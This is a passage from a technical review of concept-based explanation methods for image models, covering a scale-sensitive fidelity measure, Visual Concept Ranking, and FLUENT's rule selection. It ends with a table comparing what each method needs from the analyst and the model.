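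The measure heavily penalizes explanations whose importances are correct except for their overall scale. Suppose a model gives one class a logit of 10 and each of 100 others a logit of 0. If an explanation makes every importance ten times too small, the top logit becomes 1. The order of the classes stays the same, but the top class's probability falls from over 99% to under 3%, and the distance is about 0.97. This may explain why CRAFT picks the same class as the model 90.6% of the time yet has a distance close to the random level. Scale does not affect the correlation between the model's ordering of the classes and the explanation's, but that correlation was only 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and at most 0.15 for the others. This supports the conclusion that the explanations lose most of what the model computes about the less likely classes, although a user may not need that information.

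The comparison excludes TCAV because its score, a share of positive slopes, can't be added up into a logit. SURF also covers only the last layer.

### Testing thousands of names

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) present Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), a method for models that answer questions about images, in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Like TCAV, VCR uses a single direction for each concept and the gradient along it, but it doesn't need labelled examples. The analyst supplies unlabelled images and a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. A separate model trained to match pictures with text rates how well each word fits each image. For each word, ridge regression then finds the direction in the tested model's activations that predicts these ratings. The word's score is the average slope of the answer's log-probability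 along that direction.

Their test used synthetic pictures inspired by Elements and eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green or square and circle. They trained OpenFlamingo-4B on versions of the data in which a feature predicted the label more or less strongly, then measured the feature's real effect by intervention. The correlation between score and effect was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The other two pairs, left/right and top/bottom, showed no significant positive correlation.

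This is stronger evidence than the tests on birds or digits because it measures the model's own response. But it concerns the relative size of the effects, and a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of their variation. The failure on position could come from the matching model, which may rate words like "left" poorly. It could also come from using a single activation for the whole picture, whereas the CAVs in Elements had separate entries for each place.

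A method that only correlated the words with the model's answers did as well as VCR when the test images resembled the training data. Janizek and colleagues therefore tested both methods on images with different correlations. One feature had a correlation of −0.8 with the label during training but was positively correlated with it in the images used for the explanation. VCR gave the feature the expected negative sign in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for the correlational method. This test left out the two position pairs, which had already failed. The result suggests that a concept vector can give the right sign even when the images used for the explanation are misleading, at least for simple features.

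Janizek and colleagues treated the highest-ranked words for a real task as hypotheses. For skin lesions, they then edited the images by hand and checked the model's response.

### Choosing among written rules

None of the methods so far outputs a rule such as "striped and triangular". Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present FLUENT, which selects one from a list that experts have written. Linear probes predict which concepts an image contains, and a classifier predicts its class. FLUENT scores each rule $r$ by how well it fits these predictions, allowing for their known error rates:

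$$w(r) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r)\sum_{c\ \text{satisfies}\ r}\ \prod_i \Pr(\hat c_i\mid c_i)\Pr(c_i).$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the predicted class, $\ell_r$ is the rule's class, $\hat c_i$ is the prediction for concept $i$, and the product is over the concepts in the rule. The rule with the highest score becomes the explanation.

The synthetic test has 16 concepts and three classes, with two rules for each class. One rule for the invented class "Dadron" requires Hebda or Wexil, requires Heffix or Sorbax, and forbids four other shapes. With the best of 12 pretrained networks, FLUENT selected the correct rule for 96.7% of 300 images. The table compares that network with two others.

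| Network | Classifier correct | Concept predictions correct | Correct rule selected | Selected rule gives the correct class | Selected rule contradicts the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (without labelled pretraining) | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 94.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 66.7% |

The ResNet-50 row shows that the 96.7% measures how well FLUENT recovers the rule that generated the image, not the rule the classifier used. This classifier is only slightly better than guessing among three classes, yet the selected rules give the correct class for 85.3% of the images. For two-thirds of the images, the rule belongs to a different class from the one the classifier chose, so it can't be the reason for the classifier's decision. Mirhaji and colleagues also say that FLUENT does not reconstruct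 the classifier's reasoning.

FLUENT uses only the classifier's predicted class and how often it confuses classes, so two classifiers that make the same predictions for different reasons get the same rules, even if both are accurate. A classifier that checked only for Hebda or Wexil would recognise every Dadron image, but its explanation would still list six other concepts. Mirhaji and colleagues also did not check whether the classifiers could use the backgrounds. Adding a forbidden shape to Dadron images and checking whether the prediction changes would test whether the classifier follows the rule's ban on that shape.

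On photographs of bees, the selected rules gave the correct class less often than the classifier did for all 12 networks. With ConvNeXt V2-L pretrained on labelled images, for example, the rules were correct 85.8% of the time and the classifier 99.7%.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the analyst must provide and in whether the result depends on what the model does with its activations.

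| Method | What the analyst supplies | Access to the model | Does the result depend on the later layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concept and negative examples | Activations and gradients | Yes |
| TCAR | Concept and negative examples | Activations | No |
| Concept gradients | Enough concept labels to train a copy | Weights and gradients | Yes |
| ConceptSHAP | Class labels, and people to name the concepts | Activations and gradients, for training | Yes |
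| VCR | Unlabelled images, a word list and an image-text model | Activations and gradients | Yes |
| FLUENT | Concept labels and written rules | Activations and predictions | Only through the predicted class |
| Counterfactual edits | Edited inputs | Outputs | Yes |

Fixed-step RCAV and integrated conceptual sensitivity need the same examples as TCAV and also depend on the later layers. RCAV and VCR have the best support among the methods that use concept vectors, because their developers compared the scores with the measured effects of edits. For both methods, agreement varied widely between concepts.

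For commercial models, the choice of method can depend on what access the company provides. Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain why ChatGPT-4o became better at classifying lesions on darker skin and worse on lighter skin when the prompt included worked examples. VCR needs gradients, which OpenAI does not provide, so they studied an open model that showed a similar pattern. The two models may behave alike for different reasons. An analyst could test ChatGPT-4o directly with edited photographs, since this only requires comparing its answers.
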